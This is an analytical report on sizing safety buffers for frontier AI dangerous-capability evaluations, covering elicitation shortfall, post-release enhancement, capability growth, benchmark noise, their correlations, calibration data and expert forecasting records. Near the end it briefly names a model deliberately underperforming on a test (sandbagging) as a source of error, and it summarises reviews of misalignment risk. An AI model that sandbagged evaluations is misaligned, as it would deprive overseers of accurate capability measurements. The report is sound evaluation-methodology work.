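Suppose no technique could ever get more than three doublings out of a model beyond its test result. If techniques already known on the day of the test account for two of them, later inventions can add at most one, so a large shortfall goes with a small enhancement. If the ceiling were known exactly and people eventually reached it, the shortfall and the enhancement would have a correlation of −1, and their sum would have no uncertainty.

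Thorough elicitation moves gains out of both allowances and into the test result. METR's experience is consistent with this. Its 2024 work on GPT-4 added little to what OpenAI's post-training had already achieved. In its 2026 comparison, METR also quadrupled Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. There may be little left to gain on METR's software tasks with present methods. That can't be true of hacking, where AISI got 2.8 doublings from a larger budget.

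A ceiling can also change over time. A team that has tried every known scaffold has learned little about the next kind of training. Reasoning training, for example, raised what people could get from models that testers had already examined carefully. The offset is therefore more dependable over a few months than over the years a stolen copy may remain in use.

### What comparisons between models show

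Researchers can't observe the surprises directly, but they can check whether stronger models gain more from a given technique. The oldest systematic evidence is in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024). Ruan and colleagues combined many models' scores on ordinary benchmarks and found that one underlying measure explained nearly 80% of the variation between models. They could predict from weaker models alone how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would work as agents.

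They also predicted how much two techniques would help on school math problems. The gain from step-by-step reasoning grew markedly with a model's general ability. The gain from taking a vote among five answers, which people often combine with step-by-step reasoning, showed a much weaker trend.

Later studies are just as mixed. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually got further with very large token budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and succeeded on them more reliably. But on all five benchmarks, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting a fixed budget among ten separate attempts. On the FrontierMath problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. These trends are rough because the comparison included only six models. Still, a developer that treated "more computing" as a single source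 would miss that the gain from larger budgets rises with capability while the gain from splitting a budget falls.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing agents, giving each the same total computing. Extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of a task set. The effect of using several agents ranged from an 81% improvement on financial analysis to a 70% decline on planning. Their statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it explained only 37% of the variation in performance. Setting an allowance requires knowing the size of the gain, which the model predicted less well. The fixed computing total also matters, because an attacker with money can add agents without taking computing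 away from the first one.

Starace's experiment is the most direct test of whether better models depend less on their scaffolds. It ran five models through three agent designs on the GAIA benchmark, with a registered prediction that the gap between designs would shrink as models improved. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst design in percentage points, excluding runs affected by a software fault.

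| Model | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier tasks, the prediction held for the three Claude models, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. On the harder tasks, the strongest Claude model had the largest gap, scoring 56% with its worst design and 84% with its best. The choice of design made little difference for GPT-5.5, also a leading model. Starace turned off reasoning for all the models, and the simplest design had different tools from the other two, so some of these gaps may come from the tools. The results still make it hard to defend a rule that the shortfall always shrinks, or always grows, as models improve. In CAIS's tests of the GPT-5.4 family, the smallest model gained more than three times as many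 points from a better agent as the largest did.

Gundlach and colleagues report "relatively little shared variance between scaffolds and models". This means that scaffolds and models explained mostly separate parts of the variation in their data, so adding them to the regression in a different order made little difference. This does not establish that the two are independent, because a surprisingly strong model could still gain surprisingly much from a scaffold.

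None of these studies measured that correlation. They compared different models, and a developer can plan for any pattern they found. If step-by-step reasoning reliably helps stronger models more, the developer should expect a larger gain from its next model and add that to the expected total. The correlation should include only the part of the gain that the developer can't predict. Trends over time are misleading for a similar reason. Model capability and token budgets have both risen for years, so they would look strongly correlated even if unexpected jumps in the two never coincided.

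When Lifland and colleagues made their forecast, they named how enhancements combine as a priority for new experiments. The later studies have mostly shown that this depends on the technique, the task and the model family. For now, a developer probably has to work with a range of correlations.

### How much the correlation matters

An invented example shows what the range does to the buffer. Shortfall, enhancement and growth each vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of one doubling, and each follows a normal distribution. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the covariance terms in the GUM's formula give the total a standard deviation of

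√(3 + 6ρ).

The one-sided 95% allowance is 1.645 times that, and the expected gains are added to it. If the expected gains are 0.5 doublings for the shortfall, 0.5 for enhancement and 2 for growth, they total three doublings, a factor of eight, whatever the correlation is.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the total | 95% allowance for uncertainty | As a multiple | Whole buffer, with expected gains |
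|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 doublings | 2.85 doublings | 7× | 58× |
| 0.5 | 2.45 doublings | 4.03 doublings | 16× | 131× |
| 1 | 3 doublings | 4.93 doublings | 31× | 245× |

The first and last rows differ by 2.1 doublings, or 7.5 months of progress at the current pace. A developer that assumed full correlation would have to act that much earlier than one that assumed independence, even if both had the same data about each source.

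Suppose three teams each set a 95% allowance for their own source and the developer adds them up. Each team reserves 1.645 doublings, or a factor of 3.1, so the sum is 4.93 doublings, the same as in the last row. Adding separately cautious allowances therefore gives the same buffer as assuming that the sources are perfectly correlated. If they are independent, that buffer will fail about once in 460 cases instead of the intended once in 20.

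The opposite mistake, treating correlated allowances as independent, is more dangerous. A developer that combines the allowances by the root of the sum of squares, as metrologists do for independent errors, reserves a factor of 7. This buffer fails about 12% of the time if the true correlation is 0.5 and about 17% of the time if it is 1. The developer would need a smaller buffer if the sources offset each other. For example, a factor of 5 would be enough if shortfall and enhancement had a correlation of −0.5 and neither was correlated with growth.

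Benchmark noise is the one source that a developer can fairly safely treat as independent, once it has removed the double counting. If treated as independent, noise with a standard deviation of 0.57 doublings would raise the 16-fold allowance in the middle row to about 18-fold. Adding a separate 95% noise allowance in full would raise it to 31-fold, so the choice of method matters a good deal even for a small source.

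For the other three, a cautious developer could start with plain addition and reduce the total only when it has evidence of a lower correlation. Toxicologists treat their default factors the same way. However, the resulting buffer may be several times too large, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to find evidence of independence.

A developer could instead size a single buffer by comparing each past test result with the most that anyone got out of its next model by the end of the period. Those differences already include the correlations and count every gain once, so they're a good check on the sum of the allowances. But they don't separate the sources, so the developer can't use them to estimate how the total would change if it doubled its testing budget or kept its weights on its own servers.

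### When everything jumps at once

Two sets of sources with the same correlation can behave very differently in extreme cases. With normal distributions and a correlation of 0.5, if one source exceeds its 95% limit, a second source exceeds its own about 24% of the time. That share falls as the limits become more extreme, to about 5% at the 99.9% limit.

A breakthrough would probably have the opposite effect. The most extreme growth is likely to come from a new method, which would also raise the other sources. Suppose that in 98% of periods the three sources vary independently with a standard deviation of one doubling, and that in the other 2% a breakthrough adds two doublings to each. The correlation between any two sources is then only 0.07, too small to notice in a few years of data.

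A developer that fits a normal distribution with the correct average, spread and correlation will get the 95% limit about right. But the 99% limit will fail about 2% of the time, twice as often as intended, and the 99.9% limit about 1% of the time, ten times as often as intended. The relative error is therefore largest for the most severe dangers, where a developer most wants a low failure rate.

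Trends do break. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded the earlier trend in hacking, and couldn't yet tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so those tasks could reveal little about whether the shortfall had jumped too. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a reassuring six-month projection that assumed trends would hold, but METR couldn't rule out a break caused by a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computing.

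A developer can also test its buffer against such a case without estimating how likely it is. If one invention added two doublings to each of the three sources, the buffer would need to cover six doublings, a factor of 64, beyond the expected gains. That is about twice what even the fully correlated row of the table provides.

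## Is there enough data to calibrate the allowances?

A developer can test its buffer against an imagined breakthrough without any data, but calibrating an allowance requires many past cases in which someone fixed an allowance in advance and later measured the size of the actual error or change. A case is clean if the result stayed within the allowance, and an overrun if it didn't. The cases also have to resemble the next one in models, tasks and testing effort.

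Nobody appears to have published such a collection. Anthropic's sixfold buffer came closest to an allowance fixed in advance, and the company admitted that its tests couldn't confirm it. Developers can partly make up for the missing data by backtesting, which means applying a method to old data and comparing the allowance it would have reserved with what happened next.

### Fifty-nine clean cases

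Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that an allowance fails at most 5% of the time. If the true failure rate were exactly 5%, the chance that *n* independent cases would all be clean is 0.95ⁿ. That chance has to be 5% or less:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The developer therefore needs 59 cases without an overrun. One overrun raises the requirement to 93 cases, and two raise it to 124. After *n* clean cases, the highest failure rate that the developer can't rule out is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

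| Clean cases | Failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These figures assume that the cases are independent, but models from one family share training data and methods, so an allowance that is too small for one is probably too small for the others. By the correction used for related test questions, sixty models in twelve families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, count as roughly 60/3 = 20 independent cases. Sixty clean results would then still be consistent with a failure rate of 14%.

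### What data exist

| Source | Cases so far | Independence | Relevance to dangerous skills | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark noise | Thousands of runs, and more on demand | Good between families of tasks | Good if the tasks are relevant | Plenty for software, little for biology |
| Elicitation shortfall | Few planned retests | Fair, if teams and models differ | Best for hacking | Mostly the large gaps |
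| Growth between assessments | About 15 half-years since 2019 | Poor, since companies adopt the same methods | Mostly software and math | Good for released models |
| Post-release enhancement | A handful of score histories | Poor, since one technique helps many models | Mostly math and coding | Very little |

Of the allowances, benchmark noise has by far the most data for calibration. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's public data as covering 228 tasks and 26 AI models, which gives up to 5,928 pairs of model and task. A developer can also easily create new cases by calculating an interval from half of its tasks and checking it against the other half. However, the 228 tasks belong to only 79 families. With a correlation of 0.5 within families, they would provide about as much information as 117 independent tasks.

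Some errors don't show up no matter how many times a tester reruns the model. METR had no usable human completion times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler found that taking people's failed attempts into account would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%. Many other benchmarks provide even less data because, as *The Capability Frontier* points out, testers typically publish one run of each model.

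For the growth allowance, the scores are public but cover too few half-years. METR's series spans only about 15, with about four since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Collecting 59 would take almost 30 years. Adding more companies helps less than it might seem, because a new training method soon spreads to most of them.

For hacking, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* fits a trend to a small number of models and has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Its estimated doubling time is 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend therefore doesn't depend on any single model, but this check adds no data from other time periods.

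Developers could collect shortfall data much faster. If six companies each gave four new models a year to a second team to retest, they would have 59 retests in about two and a half years. They would need more if the results were correlated.

Enhancement has the least data. Goemans and colleagues call for better ways to measure and forecast it. They also describe a shift from looking for a model's maximum capability to estimating what someone with given resources could get out of it in a given time. Testers can check these estimates later, which would produce cases usable for calibration. Asset gain would remain a problem, because what one government learns by combining a model with its own secret data may not apply to another government's data.

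### Old cases and missing ones

Even a large collection of clean cases can be misleading if the trend changes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that hacking time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which raises the expected growth over six months from a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) backtested eight growth curves on four measures of capability. Epoch fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the later ones, then added an observation and repeated. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from separate trends for reasoning models and other models, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But a developer in mid-2024 had no reasoning models, so it couldn't have fitted the faster trend, and all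 of its clean cases would have come from the slower one.

Overruns are hard to measure when a model saturates the test. AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all the longest tasks. If an allowance had predicted a horizon of 10 hours for that model, nobody could tell from this test whether the true figure was 11 or 40. A developer should count such a case as a possible overrun. Dropping it would make the allowance look safer than it is, because the missing cases tend to be the ones with the most growth.

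Harder tests may not fully solve this. Cotra wonders whether the idea of a time horizon breaks down once tasks take several weeks, because people can divide most projects of that length into shorter pieces. If so, a doubling from 4 hours to 8 might not be comparable to one from 400 hours to 800.

Selective publication is a simpler problem. A company whose allowance fails 20% of the time would collect 59 clean cases after about 74 attempts. If it published only those 59, it would seem to have shown a failure rate below 5%.

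A lot of potentially useful data stays private for other reasons. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers. Governments also hold unpublished results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of trends in tests it had run since November 2023. For calibration, a company would need to disclose only two numbers per case, the allowance and the outcome, which would reveal much less than its test records. An outsider would still have to check that the company had reported every case.

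### How well experts have forecast

If there are too few cases to calibrate an allowance from data, a developer can ask experts to estimate it. Experts have a mixed record on dangerous capabilities, and on biology they have made large errors in both directions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030.

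The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched a top-performing team by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives o3 a score of 43.8%, compared with an average of 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialties. A developer that had based its growth allowance on the survey would have expected at least five years of room when there was none.

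The same institute later found the opposite error. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared 77 people's forecasts with the results of a randomized trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with access to AI to succeed, and 12% of those with only the internet. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, or about four people and five people. Even allowing for such small numbers, the true rate with AI was very probably below 13%.

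Virologists made the worst forecasts, with a median of 40% for the AI group, while superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) predicted 16%. Experts underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated how much AI from mid-2025 would help a novice in a laboratory. A developer can't correct both errors by adding a fixed amount to every expert estimate.

The record for ordinary benchmarks is longer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom were fairly early in their careers and expected rapid progress.

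| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasts were good overall, but the largest miss was on the hacking test. An allowance equal to the median forecast would have covered 27 of the 47 points of growth. Epoch thinks some forecasters expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores, which would have made their forecasts too low. The median forecaster also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

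A median forecast should be too low about half the time, so one miss proves little, but two surveys show a more worrying pattern. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, so almost 90% of the expected growth, measured in doublings, had arrived before the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes another survey, in which the median expert forecast a score of 14% on a difficult programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards.

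Forecasters have struggled to beat simple trend extrapolation. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. On average, individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the algorithm. Participants underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. Their accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so we can't use accuracy on next year's benchmark scores to decide whose estimate of catastrophic risk to trust.

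### Making the most of few cases

A hierarchical model lets a subject with little data borrow from others. It estimates an average for each subject and pulls it toward the average for all subjects:

estimate = *w* × own average + (1 − *w*) × overall average, where *w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²/*n*).

Here τ is the standard deviation between subjects, σ the standard deviation between cases within a subject, and *n* the number of cases in that subject. In an invented example, the average shortfall in two biology retests is 0.2 doublings, and the average for all subjects is 0.8. If τ is 0.4 and σ is 0.6, *w* is 0.47 and the estimate for biology is 0.52 doublings. With twenty retests, *w* would be 0.90 and the estimate 0.26.

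Pooling helps most with noise and the elicitation shortfall. Nguyen and Fithian used a model of this type on METR's data, with a shared curve linking human time to difficulty and a separate effect for each family of tasks. It predicted held-out results better than the simpler methods. But pooling across subjects works well only if the subjects are similar. The three measures on which Epoch found faster growth mostly cover programming and math, where computers can easily check answers. A fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Using a growth rate from programming could therefore produce a poor allowance for biology.

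Scored expert estimates are more useful for growth and asset gain, where waiting for data takes too long. Each expert names a limit that the outcome should exceed only 5% of the time. One suitable rule adds 0.95 penalty points for every doubling by which the outcome exceeds the limit and 0.05 for every doubling of unused room. If the outcome is 2 doublings, a limit of 3 gets a penalty of 0.05 and a limit of 10 gets 0.40. If the outcome is 4, the limit of 3 gets 0.95. An expert gets the lowest expected penalty by naming the true 95% limit, so experts have no incentive to go higher or lower. The developer should score a simple trend by the same rule and ignore experts who can't beat it.

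Wide defaults suit enhancement best, because its data are so scarce. As in toxicology, the default stays in place until someone produces better evidence. A developer can also fix in advance how fast the allowance may shrink. If past errors follow a bell curve, standard statistical tables give the margin above their average that covers 95% of future cases with 95% confidence:

| Past cases | Margin in standard deviations | As a multiple, if one standard deviation is a doubling |
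|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 18× |
| 10 | 2.9 | 7.5× |
| 20 | 2.4 | 5.3× |
| 50 | 2.1 | 4.2× |
| Unlimited | 1.6 | 3.1× |

This method needs far fewer cases than counting overruns, because it uses the size of each error and not just whether the allowance held. A company also benefits from collecting more data. The drawback is that the method assumes errors follow a bell curve, which a rare breakthrough would violate.

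### A retesting program for old models

Retesting open models twice a year would supply the missing data on enhancement, and the data could also cover past years. Many of the scaffolds and fine-tuning methods of recent years have publication dates, so a research group could reconstruct how a model from 2023 would have improved in each six-month period.

Open models are close enough to the frontier for the results to be relevant. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open model it tested for hacking, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general capability index.

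One feasible design would have these parts:

- **Models:** 12 open models from at least four companies, with three released in each half-year from July 2023 to June 2025.
- **Toolkits:** seven sets of tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning methods, one for the end of each half-year from December 2023 to December 2026.
- **Tasks:** 50 private hacking tasks and 50 private questions about harmless laboratory problems, with four runs of each.

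The group would run each model with the toolkit from the end of the half-year in which it came out, and with every later toolkit. This gives 66 combinations of model and toolkit, and 54 six-month gains in each subject. To limit hindsight, the group would choose each toolkit by a fixed rule, such as taking the public agent with the best score on a named benchmark at that date. A separate team should build the tasks, so that nobody can tune the toolkits to them.

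The program would need 66 × 100 × 4 = 26,400 runs. At about $10 each, the average for AISI's long hacking runs, these would cost $264,000. If fine-tuning costs another $330,000, writing and checking the tasks $500,000, and six staff for a year $1.5 million, the whole program would cost about $2.6 million. In a 2025 call for research on AI evaluations, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy expected to award between $0.2 million and $5 million per project, and listed the effect of post-training enhancements among its open questions.

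With a success rate near 20% and the noise from the earlier example, the difference between two toolkits on one model would have a standard error of about 2.8 points from repeated runs alone. The group couldn't reliably detect a gain of less than about 5 points on a single model, but it could detect smaller gains by averaging over several models.

The researchers could set an allowance from the first three half-years and test it on the last three. They could then continue the program live, recording one 95% limit from forecasters and another from a simple trend before the group assembles the next toolkit.

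The 54 gains in each subject come from only six half-years, and a good new scaffold would help most models at once. If gains in the same half-year have a correlation of 0.5, the 54 gains are worth about 11 independent cases. Even with no overruns, a failure rate of 24% would remain possible. Doubling the number of models would barely increase the number of independent cases, while each further half-year would add nearly two. At that pace, it would take another 13 years to reach 59 independent cases.

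Counting overruns therefore wouldn't let the program show that an enhancement allowance fails at most 5% of the time. But the program could replace the guessed rates of threefold and tenfold a year with a measured one. If the gains roughly follow a bell curve, 11 cases would also support a margin of about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, compared with the 4.2 that five cases would require.

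## Do explicit separate margins lead to better decisions than overall judgement?

Even with a retesting program, most of the allowances would remain rough estimates for years, and the sum of four rough estimates can easily be less accurate than one expert's guess at the whole buffer.

Suppose that experts who guess the whole buffer directly are typically off by a factor of four, or two doublings. (This figure is invented.) If the developer estimates four allowances instead, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ, the sum has an error of

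√(4σ²) = 2σ.

Splitting is then more accurate only if the typical error in each allowance, σ, is below one doubling. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the sum is σ√(4 + 12ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the experts would have to estimate each allowance about 3.2 times as accurately as the whole.

Benchmark noise probably meets this standard, since its standard deviation was about 0.57 doublings in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Growth may not, because past forecasts were often off by one to two doublings. If the error is 0.57 doublings for noise and one doubling for each of the other three allowances, the sum is off by about 1.8 doublings when the errors are independent, which is slightly better than the direct guess. When those three errors have a correlation of 0.5, the sum is off by 2.5 doublings, which is clearly worse. Nobody appears to have measured how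 well experts can guess a whole buffer, so the evidence has to come from other fields.

### Formulas and experts

Psychologists have long compared two ways of combining evidence, which Grove and Meehl (1996) call clinical and mechanical in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, someone weighs the evidence informally, sometimes after discussing it with colleagues. The mechanical method applies a fixed procedure, such as an equation. Adding up allowances is mechanical, while a Risk Report is closer to the clinical method.

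*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behavior. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinical judgment. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinical judgment was substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The two methods performed about equally well in the rest.

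*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) did the same for hiring and university admissions. It covers 25 samples from 17 studies that compared a formula with experts judging the same kind of applicants. The experts had all the information the formula used, and often more. The table gives the average correlation between each method's predictions and what happened later.

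| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Some of the formulas had an unfair advantage because researchers had fitted them to the same data used to test them. With the strictest correction for this, the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes but never reversed. Experts did better in only one of the 25 samples, where faculty ratings of 38 students correlated at 0.74 with the students' later achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

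Experts seem to lose accuracy because they weigh the same evidence differently from one case to the next. A formula that copies an expert's own average weights usually predicts better than the expert.

An AI developer has too few past cases to fit such a formula, but it may not need to. In eight of the 25 samples, the formula gave every measure the same weight. It beat the experts in all eight, by 0.07 to 0.17, although some of those samples came from the same study. Doctors assess newborns with a similarly simple rule, the Apgar score, which gives zero to two points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and color. When data are scarce, Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking the weights from earlier research or from the combined opinion of several experts.

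### When splitting an estimate makes it worse

The hiring studies compared ways of combining measures that were already separate. A developer also needs to know whether people estimate a quantity better in parts. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested this with 280 people recruited through a university newspaper. Some estimated a quantity directly, while others estimated several components that the researchers then multiplied. The table shows the typical error for six of the ten quantities as a factor, so 2 means an estimate of half or twice the true value.

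| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate in parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting helped with five of the six quantities above three million and hurt with three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong reanalyzed two earlier studies and found the same pattern. In one of them, splitting cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3 for six very large and uncertain quantities, but raised it from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 for five smaller and more familiar ones.

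A capability buffer is very uncertain, but it isn't a huge number. Experts may be unsure whether it should be a factor of 6 or 60, but they are unlikely to be off by a factor of 99 because they miscounted zeros. The largest gains in these experiments therefore probably don't carry over to AI.

MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting helps only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. They weren't easier when people estimated the number of Argentine immigrants, because people disagreed about each component as much as about the total. Many didn't know the population of the US, which a real forecaster would have looked up. An AI developer should likewise measure what it can, such as benchmark noise, and ask experts to estimate only the rest.

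The errors in the allowances also shouldn't all go in the same direction, because they compound when the allowances are multiplied. If four allowances are each 20% too low as multiples, the buffer is 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the size it should be. Someone who underestimates AI progress will probably set growth, enhancement and the elicitation shortfall all too low. A different person should therefore estimate each allowance, without first seeing the others' figures.

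A developer can adapt the check that MacGregor and Armstrong recommend, which compares how much people disagree under each method. Suppose 20 experts estimate the whole buffer, and the middle half of their answers runs from a factor of 5 to a factor of 40, a spread of three doublings. Another 20 estimate the parts, and the middle half of their totals runs from 8 to 32, a spread of two doublings. The second group's closer agreement is a reason to prefer splitting, but it doesn't prove that splitting is better, since everyone in that group may have overlooked the same thing.

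### How far these results carry over to AI

In the hiring studies, researchers eventually learned how well people did the job. Companies hire thousands of people and can see which predictions were wrong. Anthropic publishes two to four Risk Reports a year, and a year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that their ratings were right. We therefore can't use the hiring research to estimate how often either method would misjudge a catastrophic risk.

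A buffer also has to be the right size, which the correlations don't test. A formula that rates every applicant twice as highly as it should still ranks them correctly, and its correlation doesn't change. A developer whose allowances are all half as large as they should be, measured in doublings, may also rank its models correctly by danger, but it will act too late on every one. MacGregor and Armstrong's experiments are more relevant because they scored each estimate against the true value, but their participants answered almanac questions without any data.

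Kuncel and colleagues considered the objection that a formula goes out of date while an expert can adapt. They replied that the main components of job performance have been stable for decades. That doesn't hold for AI, where METR's estimates of the growth rate have changed substantially in a year. They also replied that experts can revise the weights if conditions change and still leave the final calculation to the formula, which applies better to AI.

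I expect the finding about inconsistency to carry over best, because it concerns the people making the judgement rather than the subject they are judging. A committee that gives a good elicitation result a lot of weight for one model and very little for the next is probably making an avoidable error, whichever danger it is assessing.

### What METR found when it checked Anthropic's judgment

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the best-documented examples of overall judgment, and METR has reviewed several parts of them. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues assessed the August report's section on misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment",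 and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

That review was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. It also concerned misalignment, not a capability buffer, so it can't show that separate allowances would have worked better. METR relied on judgment to reach its best guess.

Still, a conclusion that depends on limited capabilities will stop holding as the models improve, and nobody can work out when from the word "low". If a model were four doublings below a dangerous level, new models would reach that level in about 14 months at the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, before any allowance for error. With even a rough figure like this, the company would know when it needs to replace its argument.

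A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is closer to the subject of a buffer. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive internal data, so the disagreement wasn't simply due to a lack of access. In its accompanying study of research at Anthropic, METR explained that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Formulas did better at combining evidence in the hiring studies, but someone still has to decide what an ambiguous result means before entering it into a formula.

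Outside review can improve a written judgment. METR (2026) found in May that the February report's section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

METR could do this because Anthropic had written down an argument. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks there is still too little to check, because companies don't normally make structured, standardized claims about risk that others could clearly confirm or refute. She is writing about losing control of AI, for which no settled measurements exist. A published growth allowance would be the kind of claim she wants, because anyone with the next test result could check the allowance against it.

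### Objections to separate allowances

A table of allowances can look far more exact than it is. In the earlier example with ability scores, the total came to about 0.6, but changing one invented slope would have raised it to 0.84. A reader who saw only "0.6" might trust it more than they would trust an expert who admitted to guessing.

The developer can avoid this by giving each allowance as a range and carrying the ranges through to the decision. Suppose the total is between 2.5 and 4 doublings. If the threshold is five doublings away, the model is clear even if the total is 4. If it is two doublings away, the developer must act even if the total is 2.5. At three doublings the estimate is too rough to decide, so the developer should act until it has better data. Verbal ratings have the same problem, but it is harder to see, since one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another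 10%. MacGregor and Armstrong also found that people who estimated in parts were slightly less overconfident than those who estimated directly, though both groups were still badly overconfident.

A table that lists four sources of error sets the allowance for every other source to zero. The unlisted sources might include a misplaced threshold or a model that deliberately does badly on a test. An expert making an overall judgment can widen the margin for a vague worry, but adding up the listed allowances leaves it out.

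Experts using overall judgment also overlook things. Anthropic at least addresses this problem in its August argument. One of the argument's eight claims is that Anthropic's threat modeling is sufficient, and the listed limitations include sudden changes in capability with scale.

The best reply is to add a reserve for unlisted sources. Past cases can suggest its size. Suppose the total error in those cases had a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, and the listed sources together account for 1.2. The unexplained part is √(1.5² − 1.2²) = 0.9 doublings. Including it raises the 95% allowance for uncertainty from 2.0 doublings to 2.5. The reserve is a small undivided buffer, and the developer shouldn't let anyone use it to cover an overrun in a listed source. Because its size is based on past cases, it can cover a new kind of surprise only by luck.

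Splitting the buffer into four allowances gives a company under pressure four chances to reduce it. The developer can limit this by fixing a target for the total in advance, such as a buffer that holds in 95% of cases. It should fix the assumed correlations at the same time, since lowering them is an easy way to shrink the total without changing any allowance. Staff can then argue about the evidence for an allowance, but not about how much caution to apply.

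A public log of revisions would also help. If honest revisions were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of eight downward revisions in a row would be 1 in 256. A run like that wouldn't prove bad faith, because better measurement can legitimately shrink an allowance, but it would be a good reason to look closely at the next few results.

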